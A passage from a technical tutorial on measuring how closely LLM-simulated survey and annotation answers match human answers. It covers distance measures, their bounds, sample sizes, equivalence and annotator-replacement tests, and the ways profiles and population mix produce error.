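where F_P(*j*) and F_Q(*j*) are the shares of human and simulated answers at or below *j*. On a five-point scale, the move to "agree" gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and the move to "strongly disagree" gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.80. With only two answers one step apart, Wasserstein distance and total variation are the same, so the running example has a value of 0.20 on both.

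*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) both use Wasserstein distance for ordered survey answers for this reason, and the latter uses total variation for unordered ones. The main weakness of Wasserstein distance here is that it treats the steps on a rating scale as equal. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they may not be. The step from "neutral" to "agree" could be a bigger change of opinion than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

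If the spacing between scale points is reasonable, the Wasserstein distance W is an upper bound on the error in the mean rating. But equal means don't guarantee a small W. For example, an even split between 1s and 5s has the same mean as all 3s, but W is 2.

### The largest gap over a class of tests

Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both examples of an integral probability metric. To define one, choose a class of tests F and take the largest difference in average score:

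D_F(P, Q) = max |E_P[*f*] − E_Q[*f*]| over all *f* in F,

where E_P and E_Q are averages over human and simulated answers. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this is total variation. If it contains every function that changes by at most 1 per step of the scale, it is Wasserstein distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, prove that total variation is the only non-trivial measure that belongs both to this family and to the family built on density ratios, which includes KL and chi-squared.

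A smaller class of tests gives a smaller or equal distance and a narrower guarantee. A company that only cares whether customers choose 4 or higher on a five-point scale can use that as its only test. The distance may then be 0 even if the simulator confuses 1s with 3s, which matters only if someone later uses the data to study unhappy customers. The distance is also easier to estimate from samples when the class is small.

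### Pooled and per-item gaps

With more than one item, we can pool the answers before comparing them or compare them item by item, and the two methods can give very different results. If 40% of people approve of one item and 60% approve of another, while the simulator's figures are 60% and 40%, the pooled approval rate is 50% for both people and the simulator, so the pooled gap is 0. But the simulator is off by 20 points on each item and gets both majorities wrong.

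The pooled total variation distance can't exceed the average of the per-item distances. A small average per-item gap therefore guarantees a small pooled gap, but the example shows that a small pooled gap doesn't guarantee a small average per-item gap. Measuring the pooled gap may be enough for a moderator who wants to know what share of all comments people would call toxic, but not for one who has to decide which comments to remove.

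In the two-item example, a test that depends only on the answer shows no gap between people and the simulator. A test that also depends on the item can show one. If it scores 1 for "disapprove" on the first item and "approve" on the second, and 0 otherwise, people average 0.6 and the simulator averages 0.4. In general, if a class of tests contains every test of the item and the answer together, the largest gap equals the average per-item total variation distance.

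Even perfect agreement on every item does not show how one person's answers relate to each other. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that measures treating answers as independent overestimate how closely models match survey populations.

### Average, worst-case and quantile gaps

Comparing human and simulated answers item by item produces a list of gaps, *g*₁ to *gₙ*, which usually need a summary. The average gap is their mean, and the worst-case gap is their maximum. The τ-quantile is the smallest value *v* such that at least a fraction τ of the items have a gap of *v* or less.

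If one simulator is wrong by 5 points on each of 100 items, and another is exactly right on 90 and wrong by 50 points on the other ten, both have an average gap of 5 points. But the 95% quantile and the worst-case gap are 5 points for the first simulator and 50 for the second. The 90% quantile is 5 points for the first and 0 for the second, so a single quantile can be misleading, as the average can.

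In *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) instead estimate the whole quantile curve, which also gives the average gap over the worst 5% or 10% of items. They tested four LLMs on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. All four beat random guessing on more than 80% of the questions, but each did badly on some of the rest. GPT-4o had the most stable curve, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger gaps on their worst questions. The curves miss whatever the underlying measure misses, and the measure used here, the squared difference between mean answers, ignores how spread out the answers are.

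An average gap suits someone who will add up results over many items, because it limits the total error. It also limits how common large errors can be. If the average is 5 points, at most 10% of items can have gaps of 50 points or more. A quantile is better for someone who will act on each item separately and can tolerate a known share of failures. The worst case matters when a person or an optimization process can search for the items on which the simulator is most wrong. It is the hardest to establish, because the largest gap among tested items does not limit the gap for an untested one. A quantile estimated from tested items can extend to new items if they come from the same source.

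### Which measures bound which

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)², or equivalently TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

In the running example the limit is √(0.081/2) = 0.201, just above the true value of 0.20. Total variation is symmetric, so the limit also holds with backward KL. For the survey question on which forward KL was infinite, the backward value of 0.59 implies a total variation distance of at most 0.54, and the true value was 0.45. Some papers, such as *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences. Part I*, define total variation without the factor of ½, so the inequality becomes KL ≥ ½V².

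The bounds in the table for KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein distance come from Gibbs and Su, who collect several related bounds. The Jensen-Shannon bound follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to each half of the Jensen-Shannon formula.

| Bound | Limit in the running example | True value |
|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ √(KL/2) | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| TV ≤ √(2 JS) | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| TV ≤ ½√χ² | 0.204 | 0.200 |
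| KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) | 0.154 | 0.081 |
| W ≤ (*k* − 1) TV | 0.200 | 0.200 |

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL, which guarantees a small total variation distance, which in turn limits the error on every test. A small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small KL or chi-squared. If a simulator never gives an answer that 1% of people give, total variation can be as low as 0.01 while KL and chi-squared are infinite. To bound chi-squared using total variation, we need to know that the simulator gives every answer with probability at least *q*. Then χ² ≤ 2 TV²/*q*, a bound that appears in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024). In the running example, *q* is 0.4 and the bound is 0.20, compared with a true χ² of 0.167. With *q* = 0.001 and the same total variation, the bound would be 80.

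Pinsker's inequality also holds on average across items, so the average total variation distance is at most √(average KL/2). An average KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the average error on any yes-or-no question to at most 10 percentage points, although the error on individual items can be much larger.

### Choosing a measure

These bounds suggest a simple approach, which is to start with the decision and choose the weakest measure that protects it.

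| What the decision depends on | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which items people rate higher | Correlation |
| The share of people giving each answer | Total variation on each item |
| The mean rating on an ordered scale | The difference in means, or Wasserstein distance |
| A few questions fixed in advance | The largest gap over those tests |
| Whether the simulator misses answers that people give | Forward KL |
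| Estimates made by reweighting simulated answers | Chi-squared |

A measure of distance also needs a threshold for what counts as small enough. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that calling a KL or Wasserstein value "large" is subjective without a baseline. A natural baseline is the distance between two groups of people. When Mehri and colleagues compared real users with other real users who had similar goals on coding tasks, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.028. The best of their 24 simulators scored 0.246, almost nine times as much. For total variation, the threshold can come from the decision being made. For example, a pollster who can tolerate an error of 3 points in any reported share needs a distance of at most 0.03.

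## Testing the gap with samples

The distances in the last section depend on P, which we can only estimate from a sample of human answers. A pollster who can tolerate an error of 3 points has to use this sample to show that the gap is probably no larger than that. A few dozen people can be enough to reveal a large gap, but showing that a gap is small takes hundreds or thousands.

### Test divergence

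If the researcher fixes a class of tests in advance, the simplest gap to estimate is the largest gap over that class. Its sample estimate has no standard name, so we will call it the test divergence. The most similar named measure is probably the one in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* (2023), which fits one model to two samples combined and then compares the model's average loss on each.

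Let *f*₁ to *fₘ* be the tests. Given *n* human answers *yᵢ* in contexts *cᵢ*, and simulated answers *ŷᵢ* in the same contexts, the test divergence is

D̂ = max over *j* of | (1/*n*) Σ *fⱼ*(*yᵢ*, *cᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ *fⱼ*(*ŷᵢ*, *cᵢ*) |.

To estimate it:

1. Write down the tests, such as "does this answer approve?"
2. Draw items at random from the source of interest. They must be held out, meaning that nobody has used them to train, prompt or select the simulator.
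3. Collect one or more human answers to each item.
4. Give the simulator the same contexts and sample its answers.
5. Score both sets of answers with every test, and take the largest difference in averages.
6. Attach a confidence bound.

The sampling method in step 4 can change the result a lot. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, obtained answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways. When the model stated the distribution of human answers it expected, its median divergence from people on text experiments was 0.11. When the researchers ran it ten times and counted its answers, the median was 0.29, largely because it kept giving the same answer. The two methods amount to different simulators, so a result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

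For step 6, we can use Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* independent scores lie between 0 and 1, then

Pr(|sample average − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

Suppose we can run the simulator on enough items to know its averages almost exactly, so only the human averages are uncertain. To estimate a human approval rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and get *n* = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 people. If 40% of them approve and the simulator's rate is 60%, the true gap is between 15 and 25 points, with 95% confidence.

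With several tests, there are more chances for at least one average to be badly off. The union bound says that this probability is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so *m* tests need

*n* = ln(2*m* / 0.05) / (2ε²).

Correcting for multiple tests requires 1,337 people for 20 tests and only 2,120 for 1,000 tests. Skipping the correction is risky because, with 738 people and 20 unrelated yes-or-no tests, the largest difference would typically be about 4 points even for a perfect simulator. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares people's and models' judgments of what is reasonable, uses the same idea, called the Bonferroni correction. It covers 25 questions, so each question has to meet a threshold of 0.05/25 = 0.002 to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

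Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores and any sample size. The usual normal approximation gives 385 people instead of 738. If we have only one simulated answer per item, the simulator's average is uncertain too. Each item then contributes a difference that can range from −1 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many items, or 2,952.

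### Detecting a gap

It takes far fewer people to show that a large gap exists than to measure it precisely. The number depends on the power we want, which is the probability of detecting a gap that is really there. If the simulator's approval rate is known to be 60%, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power with these numbers of people:

| True human approval | Gap | People needed |
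|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | about 47 |
| 50% | 10 points | about 191 |
| 55% | 5 points | about 761 |
| 57% | 3 points | about 2,100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. If simulated answers are also scarce, detecting the 20-point gap takes about 97 human answers and 97 simulated ones.

For ordered answers, researchers often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap over all tests of the form "is the answer at or below *x*?" For large samples of *n*₁ human and *n*₂ simulated answers, *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* gives the cutoff at significance level α as

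√(½ ln(2/α)) × √((*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂)).

With 200 answers on each side, the gap has to exceed 13.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 738 people and unlimited simulated answers, the cutoff is 5 points, the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single test. Checking every threshold at once doesn't raise the cutoff because the thresholds overlap so much.

The same paper also uses a permutation test, which works with any measure of distance. The researcher randomly reassigns the human and simulated answers to two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two distributions probably differ. The paper applied this test to 498 contentious survey questions using GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, and found a difference on at least 75% of the questions for every demographic group.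 However, a permutation test only checks whether P and Q are identical, and doesn't put an upper bound on the distance between them.

### Free text and log-loss

Total variation is the largest gap over all possible tests, and for free text we can't estimate it by comparing frequencies in samples. If 1,000 people each write a paragraph, probably no simulated paragraph will exactly match any of theirs. The event "the answer is one of these 1,000 paragraphs" then has a frequency of 1 in the human sample and 0 in the simulated one, so the sample distance is 1 even for a perfect simulator. In new samples, human or simulated, the same event would almost never happen.

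For a question with *k* options, total variation is the largest gap over the 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways to divide the options into two groups. Five options give 15 tests, and by the union bound 1,280 people are enough to estimate the distance to within 5 points. The same calculation gives about 139,000 people for 1,000 options, and there are vastly more than 1,000 possible paragraphs. If the set of tests is fixed instead, the number of people needed depends only on the number of tests, so 20 tests need 1,337 people whether the answers are ticked boxes or essays. But the simulator may differ from people in a way that none of the 20 tests detects.

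Another option is to sort texts into a manageable number of groups. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) used a score called MAUVE, which turns each text into a vector, clusters the vectors, and compares how often human and simulated texts fall in each cluster. The score is 1 when the clustered distributions match. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, scored 0.95 to 0.97 at imitating people in three sets of conversations, and assistant models scored well below that. MAUVE can only detect differences that the vectors record, and Kang and colleagues caution that vectors designed to capture meaning tend to lose how something was said.

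When a simulator reports probabilities, we can also calculate its log-loss, the average of −log Q(*y* | *c*) over human answers. This requires only one answer per item, and it works for free text. But for a fixed context,

average log-loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy of human answers, which is usually unknown. In the running example, the log-loss is 0.754, made up of 0.673 for human entropy and 0.081 for the KL divergence. Without the first number we can't get the second. A log-loss of 0.673 could come from a perfect simulator on a 60-40 item, or from one that gives a probability of only 51% to an answer that everybody gives. If two simulators face the same human answers, the entropy cancels, so log-loss can show which has the smaller KL divergence but not whether either is good.

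Kang and colleagues compare a model's log-loss on human text with its average log-loss on its own output. The two should be equal if Q matches P. They were nearly equal for base models, but assistant models had much higher log-loss on human text than on their own. A large difference is good evidence of a mismatch. Equality is weak evidence that Q matches P, because a simulator that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin always passes this check. Its log-loss is log 2 on every answer, whoever gives it.

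### Classifiers and Turing tests

A researcher can train a classifier to serve as the test instead of writing tests by hand. The researcher trains it on part of the data to tell human answers from simulated ones, then measures how well it does on the rest. Because the classifier is fixed before it is applied to the second part, it counts as a single test and needs no union bound.

If the second part contains equal numbers of human and simulated answers and the classifier is right with probability *a*, the gap on the test "does the classifier label this human?" is 2*a* − 1. In the running example, the best classifier labels "disapprove" as human and "approve" as simulated. It is right 60% of the time, so the gap is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20, which equals the total variation distance. A weaker classifier gives a smaller gap, so if a classifier fails to separate the two groups, it may just be a poor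 classifier.

The differences a classifier can detect also depend on its inputs. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares real and simulated answers to a nine-item depression questionnaire, after matching them on total score. Its classifier is a logistic regression on a weighted sum of the item scores. The paper proves that this classifier can do no better than chance if the simulator matches the frequency of every answer to every item at each total score.

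That can happen even when the simulated patients are very unrealistic. Suppose there are four symptoms and everyone reports exactly two. Half of the real patients report A and B, and the other half report C and D, while simulated patients report any pair with equal probability. Each symptom appears in half of both groups, so the regression detects no difference, even though two-thirds of the simulated patients have a combination that no real patient has. A classifier that used pairs of symptoms as inputs would easily detect the difference.

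Human judges can serve as classifiers too, as in the Turing test, but a simulator that fools them may still have the wrong distribution. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges compared a person's responses with those of a GPT model and chose the model as the human 70% of the time. The judges would have been right 70% of the time if they had reversed every verdict, which would not be possible if the two distributions were the same. A 70% success rate on pairs implies a total variation distance of at least 0.20.

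The model can win because judges see one response at a time and choose the more typical one. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses a numerical version of the test, which measures how often a random model answer is more common among people than a random human answer. On the earlier 55-45 item, a simulator that always approves ties with 55% of people and beats the other 45%. If ties count as half, this simulator scores 72.5% even though it never disapproves, while a real person would score 50%. The paper acknowledges this weakness and also reports Wasserstein distance and KL divergence.

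### Why finding no difference is not enough

A study that finds no significant difference between people and a simulator may have included too few people to detect one. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) used a chi-squared test to compare simulated votes with those of respondents to a US election survey, 58.9% of whom chose Joe Biden in 2020. The test detected a difference when the simulated share was 55.6% but not when it was 58.0%. With only 200 real voters, it would have missed the 3.3-point gap more than 80% of the time.

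"Not significantly different" is therefore a poor standard for accepting a simulator, because it is easier to meet with less data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) treats a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each question as a stricter criterion than a correlation across questions, but it is stricter only if there are enough respondents. The researchers were more careful with a comparison across 11 neighborhoods, where they did not run a significance test because it would have had too little power.

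Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large unless the data provide enough evidence against it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis is that the difference is Δ or more in one test, and −Δ or less in the other. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

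Suppose the simulator's approval rate is 60%, the rate in a human sample is 57%, and the margin is 5 points. With 100 people, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 11 points. The difference isn't significant, but we can't conclude equivalence either. With 2,000 people, the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. The difference is now significant, but the whole interval is within the margin, so the two rates are equivalent for the pollster's purposes. Even if the true gap were 0, the pollster would need about 820 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

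### TOST on MovieLens and PolitiFact

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied TOST to agreement within a group of raters. The researchers measured the group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaced one person at a time with an LLM (GPT-4o mini) and measured it again. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant repeating this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. They based the equivalence margin on the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people.

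| | MovieLens (film ratings) | PolitiFact (truth of political statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with the LLM substituted | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with random labels substituted | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| TOST p-value for the LLM | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The LLM passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact, although it barely changed agreement on either. He et al. attribute the failure to greater variability in the PolitiFact results. They suggest that LLMs imitate shared tastes in films more easily than judgments that depend on knowledge and political beliefs.

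The p-values deserve some skepticism because the t-tests use the number of bootstrap resamples as the sample size. A researcher can therefore change the p-value by drawing more resamples, without collecting any new data. The PolitiFact comparison was also insensitive, because replacing one person in a group of 43 can't change overall agreement much. Random labels reduced agreement by only 0.008, and their TOST p-value of 0.092 was lower than the LLM's. The experiment illustrates why similar averages don't establish equivalence, but it is weak evidence about which tasks LLMs can do.

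### The alternative annotator test

Someone who wants good labels may only need to test whether a judge is at least nearly as good as a person, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. A judge that agrees with people more than people agree with each other would fail an equivalence test, even though it could be an excellent replacement.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of this kind that compares an LLM with each human rater in turn. It needs at least three people and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items:

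1. Set aside one person. On each item, compare that person's label with the labels of the remaining people, and do the same for the LLM's label. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
2. Calculate ρ_LLM, the share of items on which the LLM scores at least as well as the person, and ρ_human, the share on which the person scores at least as well as the LLM. Ties count toward both.
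3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_LLM > ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the number of tests with a procedure that limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people the LLM beats. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

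Suppose the LLM does better than a particular expert on 20 of 100 items, the expert does better on 25, and they tie on 55. Then ρ_LLM is 0.75 and ρ_human is 0.80. With ε = 0.2, the t-statistic is about −2.2, so the LLM wins before the correction in step 4. With ε = 0.1, it is about −0.7, and the LLM doesn't win. The same labels can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six LLMs that newer models have since overtaken. With simple prompts, at least one LLM passed on eight of the datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, which rates summaries, although three passed on a smaller sample of SummEval after seeing four examples. Nearly every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. LLMs that passed usually needed fewer than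 100 items with ε = 0.2, and typically 100 to 150 with ε = 0.1.

A pass does not show that Q matches P. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label. On the 55-45 item, that judge would always approve. A model can also pass because its ratings are skewed in the same way as people's. In SummEval, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral's small model passed on this aspect because it gave similarly skewed ratings, even though its correlation with human ratings across the whole dataset was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

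### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person for a separate t-test. Many datasets don't meet these requirements, because crowd workers often label only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that works without shared raters or any record of their identities.

AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both. If R_h is the agreement of the human panel and R_m that of the mixed panel, the adjusted difference is

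R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

After 300 repetitions, the LLM passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted differences is above 0. The last term is a margin that allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the researcher needs to be confident that the mixed panel's agreement is above 0.56.

In simulations with known correct labels, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters when it had 100 items, and 98% when it had 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. It also did better than the two earlier tests on data that suited all three, probably because it pools everyone's labels instead of splitting them by person.

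Omar and colleagues then tested 18 LLMs on 20 real datasets, 11 of which did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 (47%) when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted, though each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every LLM passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasion. LLMs that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass.

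One image dataset had known correct labels, so the verdicts could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so the test is easiest to pass when people agree least. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which the PolitiFact data above would not meet. The test also can't detect errors that people and the LLM share.

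The test can also hide poor performance on a minority of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when the panels came from all raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three failed for Latinx raters. To preserve the variety of human answers, researchers can use a two-sided version, which also rejects an LLM that makes the panel agree too much. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, agreement was higher than among people alone.

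### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget of *T* human answers, a researcher can ask one person about each of *T* items, or *K* people about each of *T*/*K* items. For an average over all items, such as the overall approval rate, one answer per item is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula for prompts and model responses that applies equally well to items and raters:

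variance = (*K* × V_between + V_within) / *T*,

where V_between is the variance of the true averages across items and V_within is the typical variance of answers to a single item. Only the first term depends on *K*. Suppose overall approval is 40%, V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.20. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 1.5 points for 1,000 items with one rater each, and 2.4 points for 100 items with ten raters each. The second design is only as precise as 400 answers to 400 different items.

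The average per-item gap is different, because one answer is a poor estimate of the distribution for its item. If a perfect simulator gives 55% approval on the 55-45 item and we compare it with a single human answer, the simulator seems to be wrong by 49.5 points on average. The apparent error is about 13 points with ten answers and 4 with 100. Adding items doesn't help, since each one has the same bias.

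Studies of how to divide a rating budget favor different splits, but they measured different outcomes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating for each of *n* documents than with two ratings for each of *n*/2. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons of models more reproducible for the same budget.

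A later study, *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, helps explain the conflict. It tested thousands of ways to divide a budget of ratings between items and raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, accuracy against the majority vote benefited from many items with a few raters each, while total variation benefited from fewer items with many more raters each. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if they were divided well, which usually meant more than ten raters per item.

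When a measure needs several answers per item but also varies between items, the best design balances the number of items against the number of answers per item. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out this balance for repeated calls to an LLM judge. In its formula, the ideal number of repeats per item stays the same as the budget grows, so any increase should go to more items.

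A small pilot can show how many raters each item needs. *PainterBench* (2026), which collects creativity ratings of drawings, first has people rate 30 drawings to estimate the reliability of a single rater. It then applies the formula behind the noise ceiling to find how many raters would reach the target reliability. In an earlier set of drawings, one rater's reliability was 0.39, and eight raters together reached 0.84. The pilot estimate is uncertain, so *PainterBench* uses the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

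These calculations treat every answer as independent. In practice, the same people usually rate many items, so real budgets may have to be larger. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which the same people labeled batches of 20 comments. When they accounted for this, the smallest budget that could reliably separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

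## What the simulator is told, and whether answers are independent

The sample sizes in the last section assume that people and the simulator answer in the same context, and that the answers are independent. Neither is quite true in practice. If the contexts differ, a gap can appear even when the simulator predicts every kind of person perfectly. If the answers are dependent, an estimate of the gap looks more precise than it is.

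### What raters know and what the prompt contains

A person brings much more context to a question than a prompt usually contains:

| | Human rater | Typical simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Guidelines, training and worked examples | A summary of the guidelines and a request to play or predict a person |
| Interface | Layout, order of options, time limits | The text of the item and its options |
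| Earlier items | Everything rated so far, plus practice and fatigue | Often nothing |
| Personal history | A lifetime of experience, and this week's news | A few attributes or past survey answers |

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 LLMs with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered questions about change at work. The employees answered in March and April 2020, during the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. A profile card that lists only age, job and education leaves out the lockdown, which probably affected many answers. A model can also have context that the raters lacked, for instance if its training data included the published results.

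Missing context is not always an error. Let *h* be everything a rater brings that the recorded context *c* leaves out. Then

P(*y* | *c*) = Σ P(*h* | *c*) P(*y* | *c*, *h*), summed over *h*.

A simulator that matches this average is perfect for the population with context *c*. But P(*h* | *c*) describes one population at one time. People with the same profile cards might have answered differently a year earlier, and a simulator given only the cards could not reflect that difference.

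### Right answers from the wrong mix of people

Suppose a population contains two groups, and the simulator predicts both of them perfectly. The only mistake is in the mix of profiles:

| | Approve (people and simulator) | Share of real population | Share of simulated profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Group B | 20% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Overall approval | | 40% | 60% |

This reproduces the 20-point gap in the running example even though every conditional distribution is correct. The gap equals the error in group A's share (1/3) times the difference between the groups (60 points). If the groups had the same opinion, the wrong mix would cause no gap.

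Errors can also cancel. If the simulator used the same wrong mix but gave group A an approval rate of 50%, overall approval would be exactly 40%, even though the rate for group A, which makes up about two-thirds of the simulated people, was off by 30 points. Comparing answers within each group would reveal this error, which pooling hides.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) defines the mix of profiles separately from the response to each profile, for both people and the simulator. Reweighting can correct a wrong mix if we know each profile's real share, but correcting wrong responses takes a better simulator or some human data.

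### ReliMap's three sources of error

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, split the error further in a framework called ReliMap. A simulation samples individuals *u*, builds a profile *x* for each one, and generates a response *y* to the scenario:

Q(*y*) = Σ Q(*u*) Q(*x* | *u*) Q(*y* | *x*, *u*), summed over *u* and *x*.

The human distribution has the same form with P in place of Q. Replacing one factor at a time and applying the triangle inequality gives a bound, which in terms of total variation is

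TV(P, Q) ≤ average response gap + average profile gap + gap in who is sampled.

Each gap is a total variation distance. The response gap is averaged over real people and their real profiles, and the profile gap is averaged over real people. In the two-group example, the response and profile gaps are 0 and the sampling gap is 1/3, so the bound is 33 percentage points and the true gap is 20.

The paper's final bound is much looser than the weighted version above because it drops the probabilities and adds up the errors for every individual, profile and answer. With 1,000 individuals, one profile each, and a response gap of 20 points for everyone, the final bound is 400 for a distance that can't exceed 2, while the weighted bound is 20 points.

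Wang and colleagues conclude that improving one part alone can't make a simulation reliable, but the bound doesn't prove this. It shows that the overall gap disappears if all three errors disappear, but the gap can also be small because the errors cancel out.

Their experiments are more informative. The researchers tested 11 LLMs on party preference in Germany, views on immigration and the power of religious organizations, and reactions on Chinese social media to a company's stock collapse. With no profile, the total variation distance from human answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.83. For GPT-4.1 on party preference, the distance was 0.67 with no profile, 0.30 with 20 of the 100 available attributes, and 0.16 with all of them. In most cases, the choice of attributes mattered more than their number. When the researchers measured each attribute separately, the most informative fifth accounted for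 about half of the total predictive information.

Predicting individuals more accurately did not always make the simulated population more accurate. In 26% of the steps that added profile information, individual accuracy and population accuracy moved in opposite directions. For example, one model predicted more individuals correctly when it received a quarter of the immigration attributes instead of an eighth. But its excess of "quite good" answers grew from 4 points to 13, which moved the overall distribution further from the real one.

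### How much a profile can add

Short profiles also limit how much simulated people can differ from each other. *The Average Patient* expresses this as an "information budget". For a questionnaire with several items,

H(all answers) ≤ I(profile; answers) + Σ H(answer *k* | profile),

where H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the profile tells us about the answers. Simulated people can therefore differ only because their profiles lead to different answers or because individual answers are random. A prompt that names one of four levels of depression contributes at most 2 bits. A set of 400 different patient descriptions could contribute up to 8.6 bits, enough to give every patient a different set of answers.

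The 17 models in the study simulated patients who varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Better context helped, and having a model put a real patient's symptom profile into words for a simulated interview restored half to two-thirds of the variation.

### Adding a rater's own history

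A prompt can also include the same person's earlier judgments. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments. Annotators compared two chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either reply or "neutral". The researchers logged clicks and timings, then played the session back and recorded each annotator's explanations.

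Four LLMs were given between one and eight of a person's earlier judgments, with or without this extra material, and predicted that person's verdict on a new pair. The table shows average accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

| Added to the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Earlier judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
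| Judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, logs and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |

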